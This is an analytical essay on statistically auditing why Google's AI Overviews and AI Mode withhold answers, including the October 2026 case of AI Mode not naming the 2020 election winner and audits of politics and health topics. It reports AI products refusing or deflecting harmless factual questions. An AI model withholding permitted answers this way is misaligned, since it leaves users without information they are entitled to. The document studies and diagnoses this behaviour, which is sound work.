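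The repeated searches must be independent. Thirty searches in one minute could all hit the same outage or the same stored copy of a page, and might provide little more information than one. The auditor should spread them out over time, like the searches in the main collection.

Testing many queries and then singling out those that were never answered reintroduces the problem of multiple comparisons. A query with an answer rate of 13.7 percent has about a 1 percent chance of getting no answer in 30 tries. Among 200 such queries, two or three would probably go unanswered every time by chance. The auditor should rerun the unanswered queries and count only the new tries.

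### Adjusting for form, length and date

Queries cannot always be matched. Those from a log or a list of trends vary in form and length, and this variation alone can create a gap. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 questions and used Gemini to turn each into a string of keywords. Google returned an overview for 86.2 percent of the questions and 76.5 percent of the keyword versions.

Suppose 80 percent of the comparison queries are questions but only 30 percent of the sensitive ones are. With those two rates, this difference in form would produce a gap of about 5 points even if the topic had no effect. With the rates Xu and colleagues found for questions and other queries, the gap would be about 28 points, nearly twice the gap in the constructed example.

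Regression estimates the effect of the topic while holding the other features constant. The usual model for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which works with the odds of an answer, *r*/(1 − *r*):

log[*r*/(1 − *r*)] = β₀ + β₁·topic + β₂·form + β₃·length + β₄·date + *u*

Topic is 1 for a sensitive query and 0 for a comparison query, so β₁ is the difference between a sensitive query and a comparison query of the same form, length and date. The term *u* is a random effect, a separate adjustment for each template, assumed to follow a bell curve around zero. These adjustments account for templates that get more or fewer answers than their other features predict, and for the similarity between queries built from the same template. If the wordings of one topic come from different templates, the topic needs its own random effect too.

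A single yes-or-no variable for questions is too crude. In the data from Xu and colleagues, questions beginning with "how" got an overview 84.3 percent of the time and those beginning with "did" only 39.8 percent. Among queries that were not questions, the rate was 9.9 percent for one word, 3.4 percent for two and 12.6 percent for three. A straight line can't describe that pattern, so the auditor should treat each length as a separate category. Each date should also be its own category, because a news event can raise or lower the rate for a day.

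Few readers think in odds, so the auditor should convert the result into percentage points. To do this, the software makes two predictions of the answer rate for each query, one as if its topic were sensitive and one as if it were not, and averages the differences across all queries.

Regression is rarely worth the trouble for well-matched pairs, because the two queries already share their form, length and date. It is more useful for unmatched queries, for separating several influences at once, or when many topics have only a few queries each. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, show that models with random effects can also separate variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST notes that these models often give more precise results but need more assumptions. They cannot isolate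 the effect of topic if every sensitive query is a keyword search and every comparison query is a question, because no two queries then differ only in topic.

### Reporting that there is no gap

A large p-value doesn't show that a platform treats two topics alike, because the audit may just have been too small. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends several methods that can support a claim of no meaningful difference, including the equivalence test. For this test, the auditor needs the smallest gap that counts as meaningful, which should already be in the registered plan. The platform passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies within that distance of zero. The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because the test checks each end separately at the 5 percent level.

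Suppose a second audit of 200 independent pairs finds 24 in which only the comparison query got an answer and 20 in which only the sensitive one did. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.55. The 90 percent interval runs from 7.5 points against the sensitive topic to 3.5 points in its favour. The auditor can report that the two rates are equivalent if the plan set the smallest meaningful gap at 10 points, but the result is inconclusive if the plan set it at 5. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would run from 4.4 points against to 0.4 in favour, and the rates would be equivalent under the 5-point threshold too.

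The same applies to published null results. Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between locations, which is more reassuring the smaller the difference their sample could have detected. A useful report of a null result therefore gives the gap, its interval, the smallest meaningful gap, the flicker rate and the number of separate topics, so that readers can tell a careful audit from one too small to detect a meaningful gap.

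Because *D* is an average, even a precise estimate of zero does not rule out a filter on a few phrases. If 25 pairs disagree in each direction, *D* is zero, but repeated runs may show that the same 25 sensitive queries fail every time, a pattern flicker would not produce. The auditor should list such queries separately and test them again.

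## Working out why an answer is missing

A gap in answer rates shows that a platform treats two groups of queries differently, but an outage, a shortage of sources or a rule about the topic could each produce that gap. To tell the causes apart, an auditor changes one thing at a time and looks for a result that only some of the causes would produce. The table lists the main causes along the path from query to page.

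| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or bot detection | Everyday control queries fail too, or the ordinary results look wrong | Run the controls; type a few queries by hand |
| Feature not offered in that country or language | No AI answers there on any subject | Run the controls from the same place in the same language |
| Account setting or experiment | Different accounts or browser profiles get different results at the same moment | Repeat signed out and with several new profiles |
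| Block on a phrase or name | Answers disappear whenever the words appear, even in harmless questions | Keep the meaning and change the words, then do the reverse |
| Filter on a topic | Answers stay missing after rewording and usually after translation, even where sources are good | Reword, translate and swap names |
| Caution about current events | Answers return as news coverage fades | Repeat weeks later; ask an old question about the same person |
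| Too few good sources | Answers are missing wherever the linked pages are poor, whatever the subject | Compare with other topics whose linked pages are equally good |
| Low engagement | Overviews are missing for a whole class of queries, including harmless ones | Ask harmless questions of the same class; ask AI Mode |
| Refusal by the model | The same model also refuses in the company's other products | Ask another product |
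| Failed fact check | Answers are missing for every fact that depends on the same data, controversial or not | Ask about dull facts from the same data |

Outages, regional limits and account settings can look the same as any other cause, so the auditor should rule them out first. Some causes also act together. Google holds sources on health and finance to a higher standard, so a medical query with mediocre sources may go unanswered because of both its topic and its sources.

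Each test should compare gaps between matched pairs, because a change of country or product can raise or lower every answer rate at once. Suppose the sensitive queries get an answer 60 percent of the time from the United States and 30 percent from Canada. Google would seem more cautious in Canada. But if the rate for the comparison queries also falls, from 70 to 40 percent, then

*D*(US) − *D*(Canada) = (60 − 70) − (30 − 40) = 0

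and the topic has nothing to do with the difference between the countries. Comparing two gaps takes more data than measuring one. If both gaps have the same standard error and the results are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. The auditor then needs twice as many pairs in each country for the same precision.

### Words and names

An auditor can reword an unanswered question to distinguish a block on particular phrases from a filter on the topic. Rewording searches about liver tests at first brought back Google's overviews, which suggests a phrase block more than a topic filter. If "who won the 2020 US presidential election" gets no answer, the auditor can ask "who became US president in January 2021", which has the same answer but avoids "won" and "2020". The auditor can also keep those two words and change the topic, as in "which film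 won best picture in 2020".

Swapping names in a query can mislead when one of the names has a second meaning. Fortune (2024) reported that on US election day in 2024, Elon Musk reposted complaints that Google showed people where to vote when they searched for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. Google explained that Harris is also a county in Texas, and said the same thing happened with "Vance", the surname of Trump's running mate, because there is a Vance County too. A test that compared only Harris and Trump would have appeared to show party bias, but adding the two running mates would have exposed the mistake.

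### Language, country, product and account

A filter that recognises a topic should usually block a question in French as well as in English, but a block on English phrases should not affect the French translation. A shortage of good sources is likely to be worse in languages with fewer web pages. The US group Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, on questions about the 2026 midterm elections, and in September it added Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 32 percent of the Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

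A lack of Spanish sources might explain that difference, since only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A rule about voting could explain it only if the rule worked better in one language than in the other. But the figures combine refusals with technical errors and pool all seven products, so one faulty product could account for much of the difference.

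To test from another country, most people use a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their connection through a computer there. If the same wording gets an answer abroad, the web probably contains enough material for one, so a shortage of sources is unlikely to explain the missing answer at home. However, a VPN changes only the user's internet address, and Google may also take their location from an account or a device.

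Products from the same company often share a model but not the filters around it. Comparing two of them can therefore show whether a block is in the product or in the model, as it did with ChatGPT and "David Mayer". The test is weaker when outsiders don't know which model each product uses. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google removed the model's name from the top of AI Mode in November 2026. Google also gave Pro subscribers access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which only Ultra subscribers had been able to use in AI Mode. Two people with different subscriptions may therefore be comparing two models without realising it.

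Signing out removes the effects of subscriptions and of most personal data. Google's opt-in Personal Intelligence feature, for example, draws on a user's Gmail, Photos and Calendar, Tech Policy Press notes. An auditor can run the same pairs signed out, then on a new account with personalisation off, and then on that account with it on. When Google's autocomplete failed to suggest the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life, Fortune got the same omission in a private browser window, so its reporters' search histories were unlikely to be the cause. Pressing Enter brought up several news articles about the shooting, so the omission affected Google's suggestions but not its results.

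### Later dates and linked pages

How an answer returns is a clue to why it was missing. If answers on many unrelated topics return at once, Google has probably changed the model or repaired a fault. A sudden change on one topic just after a complaint, as with the liver tests, suggests that staff intervened. If answers were withheld out of caution about current events, they should return more slowly, as the headlines fade. The auditor has to search at least daily to tell these patterns apart.

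When users get different results on the same day, it can be hard to tell why an answer is missing. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026, America.gov, the US government's new chatbot, answered some people's questions about the 2020 election and refused to answer others'. The chatbot uses both Google's Gemini and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, so the two groups may have been talking to different models.

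To test whether a shortage of sources explains the missing answers, the auditor can have someone who doesn't know which queries got an answer rate the ordinary search results. The rater records how many of the top ten pages address the question, how recent they are and whether their publishers are reliable. The auditor then adds these ratings to the regression for unmatched queries. If the estimated effect of the topic falls to nearly zero, source quality probably explains the gap. If it hardly changes, a shortage of sources is a less likely explanation, although AI Mode runs several searches of its own and may not use the pages the rater saw.

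### The 2020 election in AI Mode

In October 2026, users, reporters and Google itself supplied results from most of these tests on a single question within about two days. In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) traces the episode to a Bluesky user who posted a screenshot at 11:31 p.m. Eastern Time on Tuesday 27 October, a week before the midterms. It showed Google's AI declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. Minutes later the same user posted another, in which the AI declined to say who had won the 2020 presidential election.

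The next day, other people tried changing the year in the question. The writer Charles C. Mann asked AI Mode "who won the 2020 US presidential election" and then asked the same about 2024. He said the queries were about a minute apart and differed by one digit. AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2024, but for 2020 it referred Mann to results certified by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Bickerton reports. Daniel Pearson, an editorial writer at The Philadelphia Inquirer, found the same difference between its answers for 2016 and 2020.

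Changing the wording made no difference. Molloy asked whether Trump won in 2016 and whether Hillary Clinton did, and got "yes" and "no". When Molloy asked the same questions about Joe Biden and Trump in 2020, the AI deflected both. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI declines to say who won 2020 presidential election* reports that follow-up questions didn't help either.

Google's AI Mode withheld the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, but changing the product or the country produced an answer. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that the Gemini app named Biden and gave the electoral and popular vote totals, while AI Mode referred the same reporters to the National Archives and the FEC. Molloy recounts that Ars Technica got direct answers from AI Mode through VPNs in Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada. Sarah Fielding of Fast Company, writing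 from Britain, also got Biden's name until she switched her VPN to the United States. Google's list of countries with AI Mode did not include France, so a VPN may not reproduce exactly what a local user would see.

Google first replied on Bluesky, shortly after 1 p.m. on Wednesday, that this "isn't the most helpful response on Search". It later explained that its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or data from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that counts US votes, and answers about older elections against historical records. "There was a technical gap with 2020", Google wrote, and the 2022 Senate races had the same problem.

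Reports differ on when the answer returned. Bode (2026) saw it return while writing *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election*, which appeared at about 2:25 p.m. Eastern Time on Wednesday. The A.V. Club's article, timed at 5:08 p.m., said the problem was continuing. AI Mode named Biden when Molloy tried again at 6:35 p.m., and Newsweek got equivalent answers for 2020 and 2024 the next morning. Google may have updated its servers in stages, or The A.V. Club may have run its last test some hours before publishing.

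### Which explanations survive

These observations rule out several causes. Too many unconnected people got the same deflection for chance or personal history to explain it. Missing information doesn't explain it either, since sources were plentiful and AI Mode directed people to official results that contained the answer. A general rule against election results would also have covered 2016 and 2024. Google had such a rule in 2024, when it said that Gemini avoided election results worldwide, as The Decoder reported. The underlying model probably didn't refuse to answer, since AI Mode answered the same question abroad.

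Three explanations remain. Google's check may have failed, as the company says. An automatic filter against election misinformation may have treated the 2020 result as risky, because so many false claims concern it, and sent people to official sources without anyone at Google singling it out. Or someone may have written a rule about that election.

| Observation | Failed check | Automatic filter | Deliberate rule |
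|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode named the winners of 2016 and 2024 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Questions about Biden and about Trump in 2020 both failed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The Gemini app named Biden | Fits if the app skips the check | Fits if the app lacks the filter | Fits if the rule covers only Search |
| Connections from abroad got the answer | Fits if the check runs only for US users | Fits if the filter runs only for US users | Fits if the rule covers only US users |
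| The question about Murkowski failed | Fits | Possible if the filter was broad | Needs a separate cause |
| The answer returned within a day | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Most of the evidence that people found suspicious fits all three explanations. Bode noted that answers worked for other elections and took this as a sign of "an active choice", but a gap in Google's records would produce the same pattern if the 2020 election was too old for the news check and too recent for the historical one. The speed of the repair doesn't show which explanation is right either, because deleting a rule can be as quick as fixing a fault.

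Only the Murkowski screenshot supports Google's explanation over a deliberate rule. She last ran in 2022, and the screenshot appeared before Google mentioned that year's Senate races. But it is a single screenshot, and it concerned her next election, so the check would matter only if the software needed the 2022 result to work out when her term ends. Google was also replying to the user who posted it, so its staff may have known that their explanation had to account for her case.

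Google did not address the difference between countries. It may be related to the company's preparations for the US midterms, when it announced that it was adding official election information and live AP results to AI Mode and AI Overviews (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). If Google introduced a stricter check for American users along with these tools, a fault in it would have affected only them. Google has not said that it did. However, it does vary politically charged content by country in other products. Google Maps, for example, shows American users the "Gulf of America" and "Lake America", names that Trump chose for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario. The maps are not evidence of a secret rule, because Google announced that it was following the federal database of place names.

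A failed check limited to US users is the explanation that needs the fewest extra assumptions. Two more queries from the United States, repeated while the fault lasted, would have tested it. "Who won the 2020 election for governor of Vermont?" has nothing to do with Trump's defeat, so a deflection would have favoured a failed check, while an answer would have favoured a rule against mentioning that defeat. The answer to "Who was US president in March 2021?" implies that Trump lost, but the question doesn't ask for an election result, so an answer would have been more likely under a failed check than under such a rule. A question about New Zealand's 2020 election would have shown whether the fault extended beyond American elections.

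After Google repaired AI Mode, nobody outside the company could run those tests. It is also unclear when the deflections began, because the Bluesky screenshots show only when someone noticed them. If they began in September, when Google announced its midterm tools, a faulty new check would be a more likely cause. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous outside monitoring of how AI systems affect politics. A crawler that sent AI Mode a few dozen election questions every day, including some about the 2022 Senate races, would have recorded the start date and the answers before and after the repair.

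### Behaviour and motive

An outside audit records which combinations of query, place, time and account produce an answer. Many programs could produce the same record. More tests can rule out some of them but can't narrow them down to one, because two programs that agree on every query tested may still work differently inside. For example, Google could write a rule against answering questions about the 2020 election, or it could require a level of confidence on that subject that no draft ever reaches, and the results page would be the same.

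An auditor can therefore establish that a system behaves as if it had a rule. On 28 October, AI Mode behaved for many US users as if it had a rule against naming the winner in 2020. Anyone could have checked this at the time, and it is true whichever of the three explanations is right. It does not show who decided on the behaviour, if anyone did, or why.

People tend to infer the motive from what they already believe about the company. When Gemini would not give the time, day or place of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, it cited a restriction on questions about "elections and political figures". NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025) interpreted this as hostility to Trump. In October 2026 Bode and others saw the deflections about 2020 as a favour to him. Caution about elections could explain both cases, but so could many other motives.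 Even proof that someone had deliberately written a rule would not show why they wrote it.

Google's records could settle most of this. A log of one US search would show which step stopped the answer. If Google's explanation is right, that log would contain a failed lookup for the 2020 result, logs of searches about 2022 Senate races would contain the same failure, and logs of searches from Canada would not. Google could also run the old version of AI Mode with the check switched off. If AI Mode then named Biden, the check was what had stopped the answer.

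The software's change history would show what the repair changed. Adding missing election records would fit a technical gap, but deleting an instruction about 2020 would not. The history should also show when any such instruction was added, who wrote it and who approved it. Evidence of motive would have to come from the reasons recorded with the approval, staff messages or staff testimony, and people don't always write down their real reasons.

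## What the audits have found

Xu and colleagues ran trending searches in the United States in March and April 2026. AI answers appeared for 13.7 percent of searches overall, but for 26.6 percent of those on health, 9.6 percent on law and government, and 7.5 percent on politics. Xu and colleagues suspect undisclosed editorial discretion, but several other explanations also fit these figures, and later audits of election and health questions have made the pattern harder to interpret.

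### Low rates on harmless topics

The low answer rate for politics is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 2,166 political searches were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for their answer rate would run from 6.4 to 8.6 percent, far below the average. Sport pulls that average down because it makes up half the sample and has a rate of only 9.8 percent. Without sport, the average is 17.8 percent, which puts politics even further below it.

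But Google also returned few overviews on topics that hardly anyone would call sensitive. The rate was 3.5 percent for beauty and fashion, 8.7 percent for travel and transport, and 10.3 percent for games. For climate it was 7.4 percent, almost the same as for politics. The climate category consists largely of weather searches, such as "pollen count today", so its low rate doesn't show that Google avoids climate change. Google already shows forecasts in a separate box, so an overview would often add nothing.

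The low rate for beauty may have a commercial explanation. The Spiegel Research Center at Northwestern University suggests that overviews dominate searches for knowledge, while Google keeps its traditional results for searches by likely buyers. The beauty category is also so small that its true rate could be as high as 8 percent.

### Questions and short searches

Differences in form could produce much of the variation between categories. The rates of 64.7 percent for questions and 9.5 percent for other searches give the answer rate that a category would have if the topic had no effect and a share *q* of its searches were questions:

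*r* = 0.647*q* + 0.095(1 − *q*)

For health, *r* is 0.266, which gives a *q* of 0.31. If 31 percent of health searches were questions, that alone would explain the category's rate, even if the topic had no effect. Only 7.6 percent of searches in the whole sample were questions, but people worried about a symptom probably type full questions more often than people looking for a football score.

For politics the formula has no solution, because even a category with no questions would have a rate of 9.5 percent. Short searches could lower the rate further. Among searches that weren't questions, Google answered 3.4 percent of those with two words and 14.5 percent of the rest. Politics would have a rate of 7.5 percent if it contained no questions and 63 percent of its searches had two words. The table gives the same calculation for other categories.

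| Category | Answer rate | Share of questions that would produce it | Share of two-word searches that would produce it, with no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% | 66% | Impossible |
| Science | 39.9% | 55% | Impossible |
| Health | 26.6% | 31% | Impossible |
| Law and government | 9.6% | Almost 0% | 44% |
| Politics | 7.5% | Impossible | 63% |
| Climate | 7.4% | Impossible | 64% |
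| Beauty and fashion | 3.5% | Impossible | 99% |

In the whole sample, 45 percent of the searches that weren't questions had two words. The rate for law and government is therefore about what an ordinary mix of non-question searches would get. Politics would need a larger share of two-word searches than usual to get its rate, which is plausible because most people type a politician's name as two words.

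Short searches can explain the whole politics figure only if few political searches are questions. Even if all the non-question searches had two words, questions could make up no more than 6.6 percent of political searches, slightly less than their share of the whole sample. The limit is higher if political questions tend to be the kinds that get overviews least often. Overviews appeared for 47.9 percent of questions beginning with "who" but for 97.1 percent of those beginning with "can". Short searches could therefore account for the whole politics figure, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

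### Fresh news and good sources

A story's newness could also lower the rate, as Grossman and colleagues found for trending searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* lists rates from the search-tracking company NewzDash, which its founder John Shehata shared on LinkedIn. The rates were 60.5 percent for health news, 36.6 percent for business, 14.4 percent for national news and 5.4 percent for breaking news and major headlines. Trending political searches often concern something that happened that day, so general caution about fresh events would reduce the number of political overviews even if Google had no rule about politics.

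A shortage of good sources is a less convincing explanation. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure combining expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters gets 1 on this scale and Facebook 0.407. On pages that had an overview, the ordinary results averaged 0.636 for politics, 0.645 for health and 0.631 for hobbies and leisure. Google returned overviews about six times as often for hobbies as for politics, although the quality of the ordinary results was about the same. But this comparison leaves out pages without an overview, and political searches with poor sources may be concentrated among those pages.

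The accuracy of the overviews is just as hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each against the pages the overview cited. Across the 19 categories, they found no clear relationship between how often overviews appeared and how well their sources supported them. The cited pages supported 93.7 percent of the claims about politics, compared with 89.0 percent overall, which could mean that Google demands more confidence before answering a political question and so withholds weaker drafts. But health had the highest share of supported claims, 94.8 percent, and its answer rate was also well above average.

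### How to settle the politics figure

Xu and colleagues have released their data, so another researcher could test these explanations. For each political search, the researcher would calculate the answer rate for non-political searches with the same number of words, the same opening question word and the same number of days on the trending list. The average of those rates is the rate political searches would have if only these three features mattered. If it were about 7.5 percent, the actual rate for political searches, the topic would explain nothing. If it were 12 percent, the three features would leave a gap of 4.5 percentage points unexplained.

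Two smaller comparisons would be easier to follow. The first compares the answer rate for political questions with the average for all questions. If questions make up the usual 7.6 percent of the category, there are about 164 political questions, enough to detect a rate about ten points below that average. The second compares the answer rate for politicians' names with the rate for the names of athletes or actors. Low engagement already keeps overviews off searches for athletes' names, so a low rate for politicians' names would mean little unless it were clearly lower than the rate for other famous people.

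Neither comparison can rule out every cause. The crawler captured the full results page only when an overview appeared, so it may be impossible to check whether the ordinary results for the other 47,810 searches were good or even normal. Outsiders also can't see how earlier searchers reacted to overviews on political subjects, so any gap that remains after the adjustments for form and age could still come from those searchers' clicks.

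### State elections in Germany

Audits carried out since Google announced its election limits in 2024 have found a selective pattern instead of a general block.

In July 2026 AlgorithmWatch ran almost 4,500 searches about the elections that Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern were due to hold in September. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google returned markedly fewer AI overviews for election questions than for non-political ones. It returned none for questions about polls, but 40 to 50 percent of questions about parties and individual candidates got one. Questions about Saxony-Anhalt got far fewer than questions about the other two states.

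The comparison with non-political questions makes this better evidence of special treatment than the category rates from the United States. Both groups were questions, which removes the largest known difference in form. Reuter doesn't report the size of the gap or how well the groups matched in length and in how recent their subjects were. AlgorithmWatch assumes that Google takes special measures for elections, and Clara Helming, who led the study, thinks the results point to deliberate decisions about when to show an overview. Given the earlier limits, some special measure is quite likely.

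The missing answers about polls could have causes other than a rule about elections, however. People who ask about polls want the latest figures, which can change every few days, so a general filter for fast-changing facts would also block these answers. So would a block on the German word *Umfrage*, which means both an election poll and any other survey. AlgorithmWatch could test these explanations by asking about polls from the 2021 elections in the same states and about surveys on harmless subjects, such as favourite holiday destinations. A filter for fast-changing facts should let both through, a block on the word would stop both, and a rule about elections would stop only the old polls.

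Google showed no AI overviews for questions about polls and showed them for 40 to 50 percent of questions about parties and candidates. AlgorithmWatch found no system in these results and calls them "information roulette", but the zero rate for polls is consistent. The rate for parties and candidates could mean that Google answers each question about half the time, or that it always answers about half of the questions and never answers the rest. Repeating the searches would show which. If each question had a 45 percent chance of an overview every time, two rounds would give the same result for only about half the questions (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.51). If Google followed a fixed rule, nearly all the results would match. A second round would take about five days at the daily limit of Google's researcher interface, which AlgorithmWatch used.

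The difference between the states might come from their election dates. Saxony-Anhalt voted on 6 September, two weeks before the other two, so any caution that increases as an election approaches would have affected it first. A shortage of sources is a less likely explanation, because Mecklenburg-Vorpommern has fewer inhabitants than Saxony-Anhalt and still got more overviews. Asking the same questions the same number of weeks before each election would remove this effect.

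Google told AlgorithmWatch that it designs its AI search features to be neutral and objective, and that they don't appear on every search. That reply doesn't explain why polls and candidates got different treatment.

More overviews would not necessarily have helped voters. AlgorithmWatch found that the overviews often described candidates' positions in favourable language, and nearly half of their links led to fewer than ten sources. It had also reported that an earlier overview named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office. Such errors are a good reason for caution about recent political facts.

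### Political searches in Australia

The Australian results that Weinbrand collected date from April to June 2025, a period that included the federal election on 3 May. The searches, run on phones and desktop computers, covered political issues, elections, politicians and political news. Nearly half returned an overview, according to the ADM+S Centre, so Google clearly had no lasting block on political answers in Australia. But because all the searches were about politics or news, the rate can't show whether Google answered them less often than similar searches on other subjects.

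Weinbrand sorted the overviews by structure and used regression to relate the resulting types to the queries. Searches about political issues tended to bring up long, detailed overviews, while searches about political news tended to bring up more restrained ones. Google may have intended this, since a summary of a long-running debate stays accurate for longer than one about yesterday's events.

Unavailability notices appeared most often on searches about political figures and sensitive political topics. This is more specific evidence than a low answer rate, because a notice suggests that something stopped an overview late in the process. The cause could have been a rule about politicians or a fact check, which would fail more often for politicians in the weeks around an election, when many of them change jobs. An auditor could tell these apart by comparing notices for politicians who kept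 their posts with notices for those who had just gained or lost one.

Weinbrand's data might also show whether Google changed its practice when it dropped the passage on current events from its explainer in the spring of 2025. Collection began in April, so the data may include searches from before and after the change. A public dashboard shows when and for which queries overviews appeared. A jump in the answer rate for news searches at that point would suggest that the practice changed too.

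### Health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?*, and Google returned an overview for 96.4 percent of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI models. The researchers kept only English questions about health problems that a medical professional could answer. They collected the pages through SerpApi in the week after Google began feeding wrong results to ranking trackers. If this affected their data, it could have removed overviews for at most the remaining 3.6 percent of questions.

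Agnoli and colleagues classed 720 of the questions as high-risk because a poor answer could delay urgent care or leave out something crucial. If Google withheld answers in proportion to the possible harm, these questions should have received an AI overview much less often than the rest. The main results don't give a separate rate for them, but the study's other figures imply a minimum. Only 130 questions in the study lacked an overview, so even if all of them were high-risk, Google answered 82 percent of that group. The study also gives the share of overviews without citations at each risk level. Those shares imply that no more than about 50 high-risk questions went unanswered, which puts the rate at 93 percent or higher.

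Google's answers were often worse than doctors would want. When a language model graded them against the doctors' criteria, they earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. For 2,065 of the answered questions, the doctors had named an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of the overviews made at least one such claim. The results for emergencies were better, and 94.9 percent of overviews advised the person to seek care with appropriate urgency. So either the "high confidence" that Google requires is a lower standard than the doctors' criteria, or its software is overconfident.

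Overviews appeared without any sources more often as the risk rose, from 6.4 percent of low-risk questions to 17.6 percent of high-risk ones. Some of the difference came from question length, and the gap was smaller among short questions. Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to switch off overviews when a health question becomes too complex or risky, or to refer the person to a doctor instead.

These findings, like the liver test case, are evidence against a general rule on medical answers. But HealthBench questions are unusually long for searches, with a median of 31 words. A two-word search for a disease might get an overview far less often.

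### How the audits compare

The answer rates for a single subject vary more between audits than the rates for politics and health do within any one of them.

| Subject | Queries | Source | Searches with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Questions about German election polls | Reuter | 0% |
| Politics | Trending searches | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Politics | Questions about German parties and candidates | Reuter | 40–50% |
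| Politics | Australian political and news searches | ADM+S Centre | Nearly 50% |
| Politics | Searches about a Swiss referendum | Hertweck | About 50% |
| Politics | "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |
| Health | Trending searches | Xu and colleagues | 26.6% |
| Health | Health news | Search Engine Roundtable | 60.5% |
| Health | Yes-or-no questions about pregnancy and babies | Hu and colleagues | 76–87% |
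| Health | Long questions from HealthBench | Agnoli and colleagues | 96.4% |

Google gave AI answers to trending health searches more than three times as often as to trending political ones. Among full questions, however, the answer rates for HealthBench and for a template asking what American politicians are known for differed by less than three percentage points. The samples come from different teams and dates, so the small difference means little. But the similar rates are hard to reconcile with a general filter on politicians, which would also have blocked the template questions. Google might still treat less bland questions differently, such as those about a politician's health or criminal record.

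An audit's date also matters because Google has been showing overviews more widely. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, they were available in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, and appeared on a growing share of searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the web analytics company Similarweb found them on about 43 percent of all queries, up from about 15 percent, while its competitor Semrush put the figure at 48 percent. Weinbrand's 2025 figure may therefore be too low now. The same numbers show how unusual trending searches are compared with queries overall.

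Once the form of the queries is taken into account, the audits consistently show that Google does not exclude politics or health as a whole, but that searches about events in progress get fewer or more cautious overviews. Searches about polls got none in Germany, political news got leaner ones in Australia, and breaking news had the lowest rate in the NewzDash figures. Searches about a politician's general record or a long-running issue are much more likely to get an answer. Caution about recent facts would explain most of this pattern, but it explains less well why election questions as a group got fewer overviews than non-political ones in Germany. That gap is the best evidence so far of a rule specific to elections.

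None of these rates covers AI Mode, where the clearest individual cases occurred. So far, only journalists and users have tested the questions about Trump's health and the 2020 election. An auditor would need to run matched pairs through AI Mode to learn whether it is more selective about politics than AI Overviews.

### Explicit and dangerous topics

Google's public policy mentions explicit and dangerous topics, but the audits contain almost no evidence about them. Xu and colleagues have no category for drugs, weapons, sex or self-harm. The log of Bing searches that Grossman and Hu used excluded offensive and pornographic queries. HealthBench may include questions about overdoses or suicidal thoughts, but Agnoli and colleagues grouped its questions by the kind of help a person needed, so their results don't give a rate for either subject.

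Conspiracy theories are the nearest subject researchers have tested. A team at the ADM+S Centre imitated believers' searches. One search concerned the "15-minute city", a planning idea that puts shops and services within a short walk of people's homes. Some believe it is a plot to control them. Google produced an AI-written answer that explained the idea and critics' fears about control. The ordinary results included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting conspiracy beliefs, so leaving out the AI answer would not have kept searchers away from such material.

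Common Sense Media's tests on children's accounts come closest to covering the topics in Google's policy. Messages disclosing distress got mixed responses, but the tests didn't pair each one with a similar harmless message, so it's unclear whether the cause was a filter on self-harm or the ordinary inconsistency of AI answers. Nobody has yet published an answer rate for lawful, harmless questions about drugs, weapons or sex alongside the rate for matched questions on ordinary subjects.

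## What the law already requires

No law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States specifically requires a search engine to explain why an AI answer is missing. Several laws come close, but most are meant to protect people whose posts or websites a company restricts, not searchers who get no answer. Other laws protect people harmed by false answers, which gives companies a reason to answer less often.

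### The Digital Services Act, article by article

The DSA is the EU's 2022 law on online services. Its heaviest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which supervises these services, placed Google Search and Bing in this group in April 2023.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it reach a missing AI answer? |
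|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Terms and conditions that describe restrictions on what users provide | Probably not |
| 17 | Hosting services | Reasons for restricting a user's content | No |
| 27 | Online platforms | The main criteria behind recommendations | Not as worded |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Yes, if the answer's absence affects such a risk |
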